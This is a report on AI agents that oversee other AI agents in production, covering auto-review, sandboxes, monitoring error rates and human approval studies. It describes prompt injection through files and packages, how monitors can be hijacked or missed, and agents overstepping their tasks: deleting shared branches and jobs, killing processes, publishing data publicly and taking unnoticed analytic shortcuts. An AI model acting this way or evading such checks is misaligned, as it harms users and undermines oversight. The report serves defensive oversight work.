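# Using AI agents to govern other AI agents in production: feasibility and near-term requirements

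## What does it mean for one AI agent to govern another?

An AI agent is an AI system that chooses and carries out actions to complete a task, whereas a simple chatbot only replies in text. A *production agent* works in live systems, such as a company's code, accounts or customer records, so its mistakes have real effects. A *governing agent* is another AI system that watches production agents, judges what they do and, where its operator allows it, stops or restricts them. Vendors also sell such systems as "guardian agents".

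In this report, an AI agent governs another by applying a policy to its individual actions while it works. People still write the policy, which sets out what agents may access, what needs permission, and what is off limits. *Meet Your Guardian Agent Overseeing AI*, from the research and advisory firm Gartner, makes much the same distinction: guardrails define the limits on AI behaviour, and guardian agents enforce them.

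### A coding agent at work

Suppose a programmer asks Codex, a typical coding agent made by OpenAI, to fix a failing test. Codex reads the relevant files, changes a few lines and runs the test again. Each of these steps is a *tool call*, an action the agent takes on the outside world. In other jobs, a tool call might send an email or change a customer's record. The agent's underlying model only produces text. Ordinary software carries out each call and returns the result, which the model reads before choosing the next step. A check can run after the model requests a call and before the software executes it.

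An agent's *trajectory* is the full record of its work on a task: the programmer's instructions, the agent's reasoning, its tool calls and their results. The trajectory for a small repair may fill only a few pages, but trajectories can also grow far longer than anyone would read. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) reports that the agents involved in a 2026 hack known as the Hugging Face incident left about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a short word or a piece of a longer one).

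Most of the work on the failing test happens inside a *sandbox*, a technical boundary that limits which files, networks and systems an agent can reach. OpenAI's *Sandbox* describes the usual setting for local work, in which Codex may read files, edit them within the project's workspace and run routine commands without asking permission. If the repair needs a package from the internet and the sandbox blocks network access, Codex has to stop and ask. The request goes to the programmer by default, but a single setting sends eligible requests to a second AI agent instead.

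A sandbox restricts actions regardless of their purpose, so it blocks a useful download and a theft of data in the same way. It also limits only what its builders put inside it. According to Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, the operating system enforces a sandbox around the shell commands the agent runs, but the agent's built-in file and web tools work outside the sandbox and follow separate permission rules.

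The request for network access may be harmless, or it may be something the programmer never wanted. Sometimes the agent goes too far. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a user who asked an agent to "clean up old branches", a branch being a separate line of work on a code base. The agent started deleting branches on the shared server, when the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. In other cases an outsider steers the agent through *prompt injection*, which means hiding instructions in material the agent reads so that it departs from its user's wishes. A file might contain an instruction to post the project's secret settings to an outside address "for validation". The resulting tool call can look like any other upload, so a checker needs some idea of what the user asked for to tell the two apart.

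### Three kinds of automatic check

Claude Code lets users attach their own checks, called hooks, at fixed points in the agent's work. Three of the several types of hook differ in how much reasoning goes into the check's answer.

The simplest check is a fixed rule. An example script in Anthropic's *Automate actions with hooks* compares the name of the file an agent is trying to edit with a short list of protected names, and refuses the edit if there is a match. The check takes almost no compute, the same input always gives the same answer, and anyone who reads code can see why it refused. But a rule covers only what its author thought of. The script applies to the agent's editing tools, and Anthropic warns that the agent can still change the protected files by other means.

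A user can instead have Claude Code send a model a written question and the details of the proposed action. The model gives a single yes-or-no answer, with a reason if the answer is no. It can consider things that nobody could list in advance, such as whether a deletion fits the request that led to it, but it cannot look up anything beyond the information it receives.

The most elaborate check starts another agent, which can read files, search the code and run commands before it answers. By default it has 60 seconds and up to 50 rounds of tool use, compared with 30 seconds for the single judgement. Anthropic recommends the single judgement when the details of the action are enough to decide, and the investigating agent when the answer depends on the actual state of the code, such as whether all the tests pass. Anthropic still labels the investigating agent experimental and recommends scripts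 for production work.

The term "governing agent" covers both a model that makes a single judgement and an agent that investigates before judging, but not a script alone. The two kinds can be hard to separate. For example, the reviewer in OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the feature that answers Codex's requests in place of a person, is an agent that can run read-only checks for missing information. It rarely does so, and usually behaves like a model making a single judgement.

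A governing agent can also be the same model as the agent it governs. OpenAI's reviewer is another copy of Codex with a narrower job. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, argue that an agent built to finish the user's task is under pressure to treat an approval boundary as one more obstacle. The reviewer only has to decide whether a proposed action should run, and OpenAI can test and improve that decision separately. Separating the two roles addresses their conflicting aims but does much less about shared blind spots, because two copies of one model may well make the same mistake.

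Rules and models usually work together. In Claude Code's auto mode, fixed rules allow plainly harmless actions and a model judges the rest. The commercial label "guardian agent" is looser still. Gartner analyst Avivah Litan described guardian agents as drawing on "agentic AI capabilities and AI-based, deterministic evaluations" (Gartner, 2025), where a deterministic evaluation always gives the same answer to the same input. IT Brew describes them as a mix of AI governance and runtime controls, which act while the agent runs. A product could consist mostly of fixed rules and still fit these descriptions, so a buyer has to ask how much it relies on a model's judgement.

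### Before the action or after it

A governing agent can check another agent's actions before or after they happen. Under *approval before action*, a tool call runs only after the governing agent has judged it acceptable. Under *review after the event*, the governing agent reads finished trajectories and reports the suspicious ones. IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026) reports that OpenAI reviews its internal coding agents this way, using a monitoring model that reads each session after it ends and sends doubtful cases to people. Either kind of check can lead to *escalation*, which means passing a case to a person for decision.

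Approval can prevent harm, but the production agent has to wait for it, and the governing agent must decide on each step without knowing what comes next. A reviewer who sees the whole trajectory can notice that ten innocent-looking steps add up to something bad, but only after they have happened. Anthropic says of its own hooks that a check that runs after a tool call cannot undo it. Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues argue in *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a 2023 OpenAI white paper, that actions reviewed only after the fact should be easier to reverse than actions that need approval. Deleting a file that has a backup can wait for the evening's review, but a large bank transfer needs approval first.

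Some arrangements fall in between. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reported that in August 2026 OpenAI was expanding a system that raises alerts while a process is still running. If staff cannot confirm within 30 minutes that an alert is false, the process stops. This limits the damage to what an agent can do in half an hour, which may be a lot for a fast agent.

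### Counting the errors

A governing agent can make two kinds of error. The *false-positive rate* is the share of harmless actions that it wrongly flags or blocks. The *miss rate*, or false-negative rate, is the share of harmful actions that it lets through. Many researchers report *recall* instead, which is one minus the miss rate. A stricter governing agent misses fewer harmful actions but flags or blocks more harmless ones. *Coverage* is the share of all agent activity that the governing agent sees.

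Trębacz and colleagues give an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions by Codex inside OpenAI. 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and ran without review. The other 720 went to the reviewing agent, which approved 713 and denied 7. The totals in the right-hand column below come from this snapshot. The split between harmless and harmful actions is made up to illustrate the arithmetic, since OpenAI gave none.

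| What happened to the action | Harmless | Harmful | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| The reviewer blocked it | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| The reviewer allowed it | 712 | 1 | 713 |
| It ran inside the sandbox, without review | 9,278 | 2 | 9,280 |
| All actions | 9,993 | 7 | 10,000 |

Coverage here is 720 out of 10,000, or 7.2%. Among the actions the reviewer saw, the false-positive rate is 3 out of 715, about 0.4%, and the miss rate is 1 out of 5, or 20%. Across all the agents' activity, 3 of the 7 harmful actions went ahead, or 43%, because the reviewer missed one and never saw two others. The 43% is closer to the company's actual risk than the 20%, which measures only the reviewer's judgement, although a harmful action inside a sandbox will usually do less damage than one outside it. Low coverage can therefore be sensible if the sandbox is well made and dangerous if it is not.

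The false-positive rate depends just as much on which actions are counted. The same three mistakes are 0.03% of all 9,993 harmless actions. The rate is tiny either way, but three of the seven blocks stopped harmless work because harmful actions are so rare. Anyone comparing two governing agents needs to know which actions each developer counted.

The miss rate is also harder to measure than the false alarm rate. People complain when a check blocks legitimate work, but a harmful action that gets through is counted only if someone later finds it. With five known cases, a single verdict changes the miss rate by 20 percentage points.

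### Where the idea came from

The white paper by Shavit and colleagues is an early statement of the proposal in roughly its present form. It listed seven practices for keeping agents safe and accountable, including human approval for important actions, a reliable way to shut an agent down, and automatic monitoring. Monitoring was included because a company might log everything its agents did and still have nobody with the time to read the logs. The paper suggested having a second AI system review the first one's reasoning and actions and check them against the user's goals. This second system could be a classifier, which only sorts its input into categories, or a model that reasons in text before it answers.

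Shavit and colleagues suggested automated monitoring in the white paper, but they called its ultimate value uncertain and asked for more research. They noted that running the same model a second time as a monitor could double the computing bill. A smaller model would cost less but might miss misbehaviour by a more capable agent, although it has some chance because spotting a wrong action may be easier than producing a right one. Keeping records of agents' sessions could put users' privacy at risk. A malicious input that hijacked the agent might also hijack the monitor that read it, leaving the incident unreported.

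The commercial name "Guardian Agents" came from Gartner. On October 22, 2024, Gartner predicted that by 2028 about 40% of chief information officers would demand such agents to track, oversee or contain the results of AI agents' actions (Gartner, 2024, reproduced by APMdigest). The June 2025 announcement that made the name familiar added a definition and three types. Reviewers check AI-generated content for accuracy and acceptable use, monitors track actions for a person or another AI system to follow up, and protectors adjust or block actions and permissions during operation. Monitors correspond roughly to review after the event. The protector type covers approval before action, but protectors can also cut an agent's permissions while it works.

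Gartner also forecast that guardian agents would make up at least 10 to 15% of the agentic AI market by 2030, but did not explain in its announcement how it calculated the figure. The market was young at the time. In a May 2025 Gartner poll of 147 technology leaders, 24% had deployed a few AI agents (fewer than a dozen) and another 4% had deployed more. By early 2026, Gartner estimated that companies spent under 1% of their agentic AI budgets on guardian agents and expected this to reach 5 to 7% by 2028, IT Brew reported. The two forecasts use different measures and years, so the lower figure does not necessarily mean that Gartner had lost confidence. In February 2026, Gartner published its first market guide to guardian agents, in which it said that they "supervise AI agents, helping ensure agent actions align with goals and boundaries" (The Hacker News, 2026).

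Large deployments followed in the same year, starting with coding. OpenAI released its reviewing agent for Codex in April 2026, and by the end of that month, sessions under its review accounted for most of the tokens used in the Codex desktop app inside the company. Anthropic went further and made model review the default for many of its customers, according to its announcement *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, although business customers on its Enterprise plan still had to turn it on. In October, Microsoft adopted Gartner's name, Guardian Agents, for its own product, part of a set of tools that treat AI agents as possible insider threats, according to Fadilpašić's *Microsoft admits 'frontier models can't be trusted', unveils new security tools* (2026). Radar Digital's *Microsoft announces Guardian Agents to monitor AI agents* (2026) reports that the new controls can reduce an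 agent's permissions, block an operation or require a person's approval.

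## Why would people not be enough to oversee AI agents?

Before Anthropic made model review the default, Claude Code normally asked its user for permission to run a command or change a file. The case for giving this job to a second AI system starts from the claim that people do it badly. It has four premises:

1. Agents act too often and too fast for people to check each action.
2. People who have to check anyway stop paying attention.
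3. Some harms are permanent, so reading the records afterwards comes too late.
4. Fixed rules work in time, but they cannot judge what the user wanted.

The conclusion is that a model has to judge risky actions before they run.

Emre Kazim makes the boldest version of the argument in SiliconANGLE's *Human-in-the-loop has hit the wall* (2026). Kazim writes that AI systems make millions of decisions per second, so supervising them one decision at a time is "a comforting fiction" and AI has to govern AI. The argument's premises need better evidence than this article. Kazim is co-chief executive of Holistic AI, which sells governance software, and urges technology leaders to invest in such software. Several of Kazim's examples are also not agents, such as a fraud model that scores millions of transactions an hour but does not plan a series of actions.

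### Too many actions to check

Agents already work for long stretches without a person. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which covers millions of interactions, the typical turn in Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. When other companies' agents ran on Anthropic's models, people had some involvement in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and 67% on complex ones. Anthropic says one likely reason is that approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows.

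Reading what agents produce is slow too. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a report for the research institute Data & Society, describes five cooperating agents that exchanged 90 messages while working on one question about the birthplaces of US presidents. The log ran to 7,230 words. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the code.

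People cannot check every action, but they may not need to. In OpenAI's snapshot of 10,000 Codex actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no approval. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of nearly a million sampled tool calls were irreversible, such as an email to a customer, though its own model did the classifying. A person who approved only irreversible actions would face eight decisions per thousand, which seems manageable, but finding those eight requires sorting all thousand. Scale is therefore a strong argument for automatic sorting, but a weaker argument against letting a person decide the few cases that remain.

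### What happens to attention

People who see many similar requests tend to start approving them without reading, a habit known as *approval fatigue*. The problem is older than AI agents. In "Ironies of Automation", a paper on industrial automation, Bainbridge (1983) pointed out that designers who try to eliminate the human operator still leave that person the tasks they could not automate. These often include monitoring the automatic system for faults, which people do poorly. The blog post *Ironies of automation* (2020) quotes Bainbridge's summary of research showing that even a highly motivated person cannot keep watching a source on which little happens for more than about half an hour. Bainbridge concluded that an automatic alarm has to do the monitoring. A review three decades later, *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, found that technology had become faster and more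 reliable but that the ironies remained.

Unlike a control-room dial, an approval prompt requires an answer, but a user can answer without reading it. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. That figure alone does not prove inattention, since careful users would also approve 97% of prompts if that many were harmless.

As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt, and 25% of interactive sessions started with all prompts turned off. Without an automatic check, many users would realistically have no check at all.

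Some reports of damage by AI agents involve approval prompts that were skipped or uninformative. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents harming people's files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had let actions run without asking, and in 31 the prompt had too little information for the user to decide (some cases had both problems). For instance, a request to run a project's setup script looks routine, but the script can contain anything.

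In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 105 developers said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, but 64 of them often approved at least one type of action without a close look. Awareness of the risks did not seem to help. Among developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved actions this way, compared with 43% of the others. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which might increase both the problems they hear of and the actions they approve. These are self-reports from a sample that does not represent all developers, and they cannot show how many dangerous actions people let through.

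### One dangerous command, 1,053 testers

Anthropic measured this directly in a study it published in August 2026. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work with Claude Code in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so no dangerous command ran. Anthropic also tested auto mode, its automatic check, on the same commands.

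The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%, and the automatic check blocked 937, or 89%. Anthropic also reported that the check blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers blocked only 6 that the check had allowed. The remaining figures in the table follow by subtraction.

| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
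| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers blocked only 6 of the 116 commands that the check missed, about 5%, compared with nearly 15% of the commands it caught. Requiring approval from both the check and the tester for every command would have raised the share blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%. Six cases are too few for a precise rate, but they give no sign that a person clicking through prompts is a useful backup to the check.

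The testers also got worse over the course of a session. They blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts, while the automatic check's rate stayed flat. This decline fits approval fatigue, but fatigue explains only part of the failure, because even early in a session testers approved about five in six dangerous commands. Shorter sessions and regular breaks might bring the rate back only to about 17%.

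The study's biggest weakness is that the testers were not working on their own projects. A wrong approval had no consequences for them, and a developer with a live customer database to protect might read more carefully. But the testers may also have been more careful than usual because they knew they were being evaluated. The reported result covers only dangerous commands, and a check that blocked everything would have scored 100%, so the 89% means little without a false-positive rate, which Anthropic measured separately. Anthropic also sells the product and used the study to justify changing its default setting. Still, people on real projects would have to block more than six times as many dangerous commands as these testers to match the check. The software developer Simon Willison found it easy to believe that auto mode beats constant confirmation, but pointed out that it would still have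 let 11% of the dangerous commands through.

Anthropic's records of real use support the same conclusion, but less strongly. Among sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, serious harmful actions that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work. The harm ratings also came from a model.

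People did much better in an independent experiment with plainer questions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 Americans from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated assistant for a day of email, travel and shopping. The assistant proposed 18 actions, of which 7 went beyond its assignment. Participants who had to approve or refuse each action blocked 59.6% of the overreaching ones. Each prompt described the action in everyday language, the session was short, and overreach was common enough to keep people alert. About 79% of participants refused to let the assistant post publicly that they were travelling, but only 12% refused a call to the airport to confirm a flight. Some approvals were probably not mistakes, since a traveller might welcome such a call.

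For a second group, a model handled the actions that looked safe and passed ten others to the participants, including all seven that overreached. These participants answered far fewer prompts, yet they approved 46% of the overreaching actions, slightly more than the 40% approved by people who saw every action. A third group wrote standing rules in advance, such as "never" for deletions. Most chose "ask me" for most categories, and the group blocked less overreach than any other. Reducing the number of prompts does not by itself make people stricter.

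### Permanent harm and fixed rules

Some agent actions can't be undone. In one incident inside Anthropic, an agent tried to kill processes across roughly two thousand pods (small groups of running programs) and queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs running on hundreds of chips. Auto mode flagged the commands before they ran. If they had run, a person reviewing the record the next morning would have been too late to prevent the loss.

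An organisation has some control over how many actions are permanent. A bank, for example, can hold a payment for an hour before sending it. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, proposes that prompts show whether the user could recover from an action.

The claim that fixed rules cannot judge intent is also well founded. In another Anthropic incident, a user told an agent to "cancel my job". The agent searched a shared computing cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, although it could have belonged to someone else. The same command would have been correct for the job the user meant, so a fixed rule on deletions would either block useful work or let this deletion through.

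But a rule can limit damage without judging intent. For example, a company can refuse to give its agents administrator rights. Willison prefers this approach. In his example, a project's instructions tell the agent to download test files with a software package that secretly copies out all the data it can find. A model checking the command might miss the attack because the command looks like ordinary test preparation. But if the agent cannot reach sensitive data, the package cannot steal any. Judging intent matters most where agents need broad powers to be useful, and even there a model should work alongside the rules.

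All four premises hold up with some qualifications, but the conclusion also depends on a model being able to judge intent well enough on real work without blocking too many harmless actions. People's poor performance does not prove that a model would do well. The argument further assumes that people would do just as badly however they were asked, which critics reject.

### The case for redesigning human oversight

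In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) accept that people oversee agents badly and blame the way companies build and deploy the agents. A user has to pursue their own goal, judge the agent's steps, keep track of its plan and foresee the consequences, all through an interface that developers designed around the agent. They add that users gradually lose the skills they need to spot mistakes, because the agent now does the work that kept those skills fresh.

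Mitchell and colleagues suggest that an agent could finish a logical unit of work and then show all its changes together, instead of interrupting at every step. They also suggest that reviewers could write down their own view before they see the agent's proposal, take compulsory breaks, and regularly do the task without AI. Employers could plant known errors in an agent's output and send reviewers who miss them for a rest or retraining. Anthropic's tester study was in effect a large exercise of this kind, and a company could run a small one with its own staff. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that users may dislike systems that slow them down and that tracking reviewers' attention is a form of workplace surveillance.

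Passi and Singh argue that builders give users pause buttons and approval prompts but not the knowledge to use them. In a biology laboratory where they did fieldwork, an agent had to average the speeds of a group of fruit flies. It used one fly to represent the whole group, and the answer happened to be close enough to pass. The scientists found the shortcut only when they examined how the agent got its answer.

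For another task, the lead researcher had a better tool, a simple plot of the fly's left and right front legs. The two lines should alternate when a fly walks, so the researcher could see at a glance whether the analysis had gone wrong early on. An expert with a well-chosen signal can oversee a lot of work quickly, but choosing that signal requires knowing the work well.

Passi co-wrote both publications, so they are not fully independent. Neither tests whether the proposed changes would help people catch more harmful agent actions. Mitchell and colleagues draw their remedies largely from research on other kinds of automation and call for trials with agents.

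The best field evidence for redesign comes from Anthropic's Claude Code, which sometimes presents a plan for approval before it starts work. Users reject 39% of these plans, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. People evidently can push back when the product asks them about something they understand and care about. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who inspected the exact changes to their code were less likely to approve destructive commands unread, which hints at a similar effect.

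However, the 39% does not show that people reviewing plans would catch danger. A user may reject a plan because it is too complicated or solves the wrong problem, and plans probably need correcting more often than single commands do. Someone would have to test this by planting dangerous steps in plans, as Anthropic did with commands. Even a perfect review of plans would miss actions that the agent thinks of later. In one of Anthropic's internal incidents, an agent failed to upload a report to a company drive and decided to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. A plan probably would not have mentioned this, because the agent thought of it only after the upload failed.

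People also take shortcuts when overseeing larger units of work. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), based on interviews with 17 experienced developers, reports that they plan with agents and set limits in advance, but that some treat passing tests as a guarantee that the code is correct.

The journalist Timothy Lee is more optimistic about human oversight. In Understanding AI's *Keeping AI agents under control doesn't seem very hard*, Lee recalls getting tired of Claude Code's prompts, often not understanding them, and giving the agent blanket permission for many common commands. Lee proposes supervising agents much as organisations already supervise employees. Each agent gets access only to what its task requires, ideally in its own sandbox, and people review its proposed changes before they take effect. Software teams already test new code, release it gradually and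 make sure they can reverse it. Lee also doubts that competition will force companies to drop human review, because a week spent reviewing a factory's blueprint adds little to a project that takes years.

This works well when the agent's output can wait for review, as code and blueprints can, but less well when the work is a live action, such as answering a customer or repairing a failing server at night. Work can also pile up at the review stage. In a survey by Wu and colleagues, 55% of developers found large or multi-file changes difficult to review. A reader of Lee's article objected that a sandbox holds an agent only until the agent is capable enough to break out. Willison was later struck by how good the leading models had become at finding ways through firewalls, and took this as a reason to work harder on limiting what agents can reach.

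### Dividing the work

The evidence supports automating routine checks of individual actions, where people catch little and many have already turned off the prompts, but it does not support removing people from oversight. Lee's methods reduce the number of risky actions, and the plan-rejection figure suggests that human attention is more useful for reviewing tasks than individual commands.

Experienced users already work roughly this way. Anthropic found that new users of Claude Code let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while people with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Yet experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for beginners. The most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing technical context or a correction. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% of developers said they stepped in because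 the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading the wrong way, and only 34% because it was about to run a risky or destructive command. People seem to watch mainly for whether the agent is doing the right job, so the automatic check is left to catch a dangerous command within an otherwise sensible job.

Some individual actions still warrant a person's decision. Anthropic advises users to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves, even when auto mode is on. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists flagging irreversible actions, reviewing plans, and redirecting agents partway through a task among the alternatives to simple approve-or-reject prompts. Even Kazim would have people set the rules, decide when the system must escalate a case, and answer for failures.

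The number of cases that reach a person has to stay small. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that a checker that escalates five hundred actions a day can be less safe than one that escalates five, because its reviewer stops reading. But a short queue is not enough, since Yan's participants approved nearly half of the overreaching actions in a session with only ten prompts. An organisation that relies on people for its hardest cases should tell reviewers in plain words what the action would do and whether they could reverse it, and occasionally plant a dangerous request to see whether they refuse it.

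## What would a governing agent have to do?

A governing system has to detect the agent, establish whom it works for and what the policy requires, judge its risky commands, and then act on each verdict and record it. Ordinary software can do much of this. A model's judgement matters mainly for interpreting requests and working out what an action means in context.

| Function | What fixed rules can do | Where a model's judgement comes in |
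|---|---|---|
| Find the agents | Compare lists of running programs, credentials and code | Hardly at all |
| Establish each agent's authority | Verify credentials and work out which permissions apply | Hardly at all |
| Make written policy checkable | Enforce exact limits | Drafting rules from text and applying vague wording |
| Work out what the user asked for | Match exact names and values | Nearly always |
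| Judge an action in light of earlier ones | Track which kinds of step have already happened | Working out what the steps mean together |
| Choose a response | Match risk levels to responses | Rewriting an action or explaining a refusal |
| Record the decision | Store the inputs, the verdict and the policy version | Giving the reason, if a model made the judgement |

### Finding the agents and their authority

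Anyone with access to a model can create an agent, so a register that people fill in by hand will miss some. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (Oswal and Cadeddu, 2026) proposes comparing the code that builds agents, the systems that run them and the credentials they hold. A running program that holds a credential but appears in no known code is a much bigger worry than an agent that exists in code but never runs, which is harmless. Software can find such mismatches, but a person still has to find out what the program is. Oswal and Cadeddu have written a scanner for part of this job but have not yet connected it to their running system.

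Their system already discovers what known agents are trying to do. It refuses any type of action that the customer has not defined and records the attempt. An operator might see from these records that agents keep trying to issue refunds, and then write a rule for refunds. The system stores the names of the request's fields but not their values, because nobody has yet decided which values are safe to keep.

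Even with a complete list of agents, a governing agent may miss many of their actions. *guardscope* (2026) counts 15 paths by which an agent's actions can take effect. A check on a tool call covers a command that finishes within the call, for example, but may not cover a process that keeps running in the background afterward.

The system must also identify on whose behalf an agent acts. If the agent borrows an employee's login, nobody can tell from the logs which actions were the agent's and which were the employee's. Oswal and Cadeddu instead give each agent its own credential, which expires within minutes. But a credential identifies only the agent, not the chain of people and other agents through which it often receives its tasks.

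Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, has a simple rule for such chains: an agent may do only what every member of the chain may do. If K₀ is the set of permissions of the person who started the chain, and K₁ to Kₙ are the sets passed down to each later member, the last agent's authority is their overlap:

`K* = K₀ ∩ K₁ ∩ … ∩ Kₙ`

Suppose a bank customer asks a representative for a change of address, and the representative passes the task to an agent. The representative may change any customer's address, and the agent's software account can also make payments. The agent may do only what the customer's request, the representative's permissions and the account's permissions all allow. It can therefore change this customer's address, but it cannot make a payment or act on anyone else's account. Each permission also has an expiry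 time, which nobody further down the chain can extend.

The calculation needs no model, but it needs the whole delegation chain, which current systems often lose. *Securing Agentic AI* (Lotfi, Karim and colleagues, 2026) examines Agent2Agent, a standard for communication between agents that more than 150 organisations have adopted. When one agent passes a task to another, the request identifies only the agent that sent it, not the person who started the task or the steps in between. Standards for signed delegation chains exist, but Agent2Agent makes them optional, so agents can't rely on each other to use them.

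### Turning policy into checks

Some policies are easy to write as code. The rules in *One Policy, Four Interception Points* (2026) depend on the caller's role and cover things such as how often an agent may act. One example permits at most three calls a minute and treats three identical calls within five minutes as a loop. When the software refuses a call, it lists every rule the call broke, which makes the problem easier to fix. Rules can also depend on stored data. In *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026), a check for a simulated airline reads the booking database before a change goes through and confirms, for instance, that the reservation qualifies for cancellation.

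Company policy often goes beyond what an agent may and may not do. Joshi, Finin and colleagues (2026), in *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems*, write policies as permissions, prohibitions, obligations and waivers (deontic logic is the logic of duty and permission). One of their examples concerns an agent that makes payments:

- It must not make a high-value payment on its own.
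- It may make one if the treasury department has approved it.
- If it makes the payment, it must report it to the US financial crime authority within 15 days.
- It need not report payments to certain exempt parties.

The first two rules conflict when the treasury approves a high-value payment, so the policy also states which one takes precedence. The reporting duty begins only after the payment has gone through, so the governing system must track the deadline and alert someone if the agent misses it, which a check that only allows or refuses actions would not do.

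Translating a policy document into such rules is harder than enforcing them. Lotfi and colleagues warn that tools which use language models for the translation cannot guarantee that the rules are complete, consistent or faithful to the original. A model can write the first draft, but someone who knows the policy has to check it, because the software will apply a mistranslated rule every time. Other policies have no exact translation. In "Do not access more customer data than necessary", what counts as necessary depends on the task, so a model has to apply the wording case by case, with less predictable results.

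### Working out what the user asked for

A user tells an agent to pay the bill in a file called bills.txt, which contains an account number the agent has never used before. *Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira, Iqbal and colleagues, 2026) uses this case to show why rules are not always enough. A rule can detect that the number is new and comes from an untrusted file, but both are also true of any genuine new bill. The payment is legitimate because the user asked for it, unless someone has added a line to the file telling the agent to use a different account.

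Sequeira and colleagues therefore pass such cases to a model. It receives the user's request, the proposed payment, the source of each value, a few earlier tool calls and a short excerpt from the file. They instruct it to treat the excerpt as material to examine and any commands inside it as a sign of attack. This helps against planted instructions but does not reliably catch a forged invoice that looks real. A fixed rule that allows payments only to a list of approved payees would be a better defence against such forgeries.

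Users also rarely spell out every step. *Think Before You Act* (2026) has a model check whether the user requested a proposed change or whether an error message from a tool makes it necessary. The second condition lets the agent take steps that the task requires but the user did not mention.

### Why single actions are the wrong unit

Suppose a company lets its customer support agent read customer records and send emails to outside addresses. It does not want the agent to send such an email after reading a record, because customer data could leak. A check that evaluates each action separately will approve both.

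Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, argue that a policy should apply to the agent's path, meaning its trajectory up to the present step. They define a policy *j* as a function:

`πⱼ(A, Pᵢ, s*, Σ) → [0, 1]`

- `A` is the agent, along with what the organisation has on file about it, such as its purpose and owner.
- `Pᵢ` is the path so far, from step 1 to step *i*, with the type, input and output of each step.
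- `s*` is the step the agent proposes to take next. It has a type and an input but no output yet, because it has not run.
- `Σ` is information shared across all the organisation's agents, such as which of them have read which kinds of data.

The function takes the agent's identity, all its actions so far on the task, its proposed next step and what other agents have done, and returns the probability that the step would violate the policy. Ordinary access control is a special case that uses only the agent's identity and the type of action, so it cannot express the support agent's rule.

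The rule for the support agent returns 1 if the proposed step sends an external email and the path already includes reading a customer record. Otherwise it returns 0.

| Path so far | Proposed step | Result |
|---|---|---:|
| Empty | Read a customer record | 0 |
| Empty | Email an outside address | 0 |
| Read a customer record | Email an outside address | 1 |
| Emailed an outside address | Read a customer record | 0 |

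The software can apply this rule without rereading the whole trajectory if it sets a marker when the agent reads a customer record and checks it before each email. According to Kaptein and colleagues, most practical policies need only a few values of this kind, such as the most sensitive data read so far, the number of steps taken and whether a person has given approval. A policy that depends on history can therefore still be a fixed rule.

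Customers have outside addresses too, so this rule blocks a support agent that reads a customer's record and then emails that customer, even though that is its job. An exception for the address in the record would help, but it wouldn't cover a customer who asks the agent to copy in an accountant. In that case, a model or a person has to read the request and the email.

Kaptein and colleagues want the policy itself to return the same result every time, so that an auditor can reproduce a decision. A model can still contribute its judgement, because its review becomes another step in the path, which an exact rule can check. For example, the company could change its rule so that after an agent has read a customer record, it can send an outside email only if the path contains a reviewing agent's approval of that email.

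Such an approval can go out of date. In an example from *Runtime Control for AI Agents* (2026), an insurance agent may approve claims below $5,000 without senior review. It approves one for $4,800, but before the payment goes out, a new estimate puts the loss at $7,200. The approval was valid when the agent gave it, but the loss is now above the agent's limit, so the system has to check again at the moment of payment.

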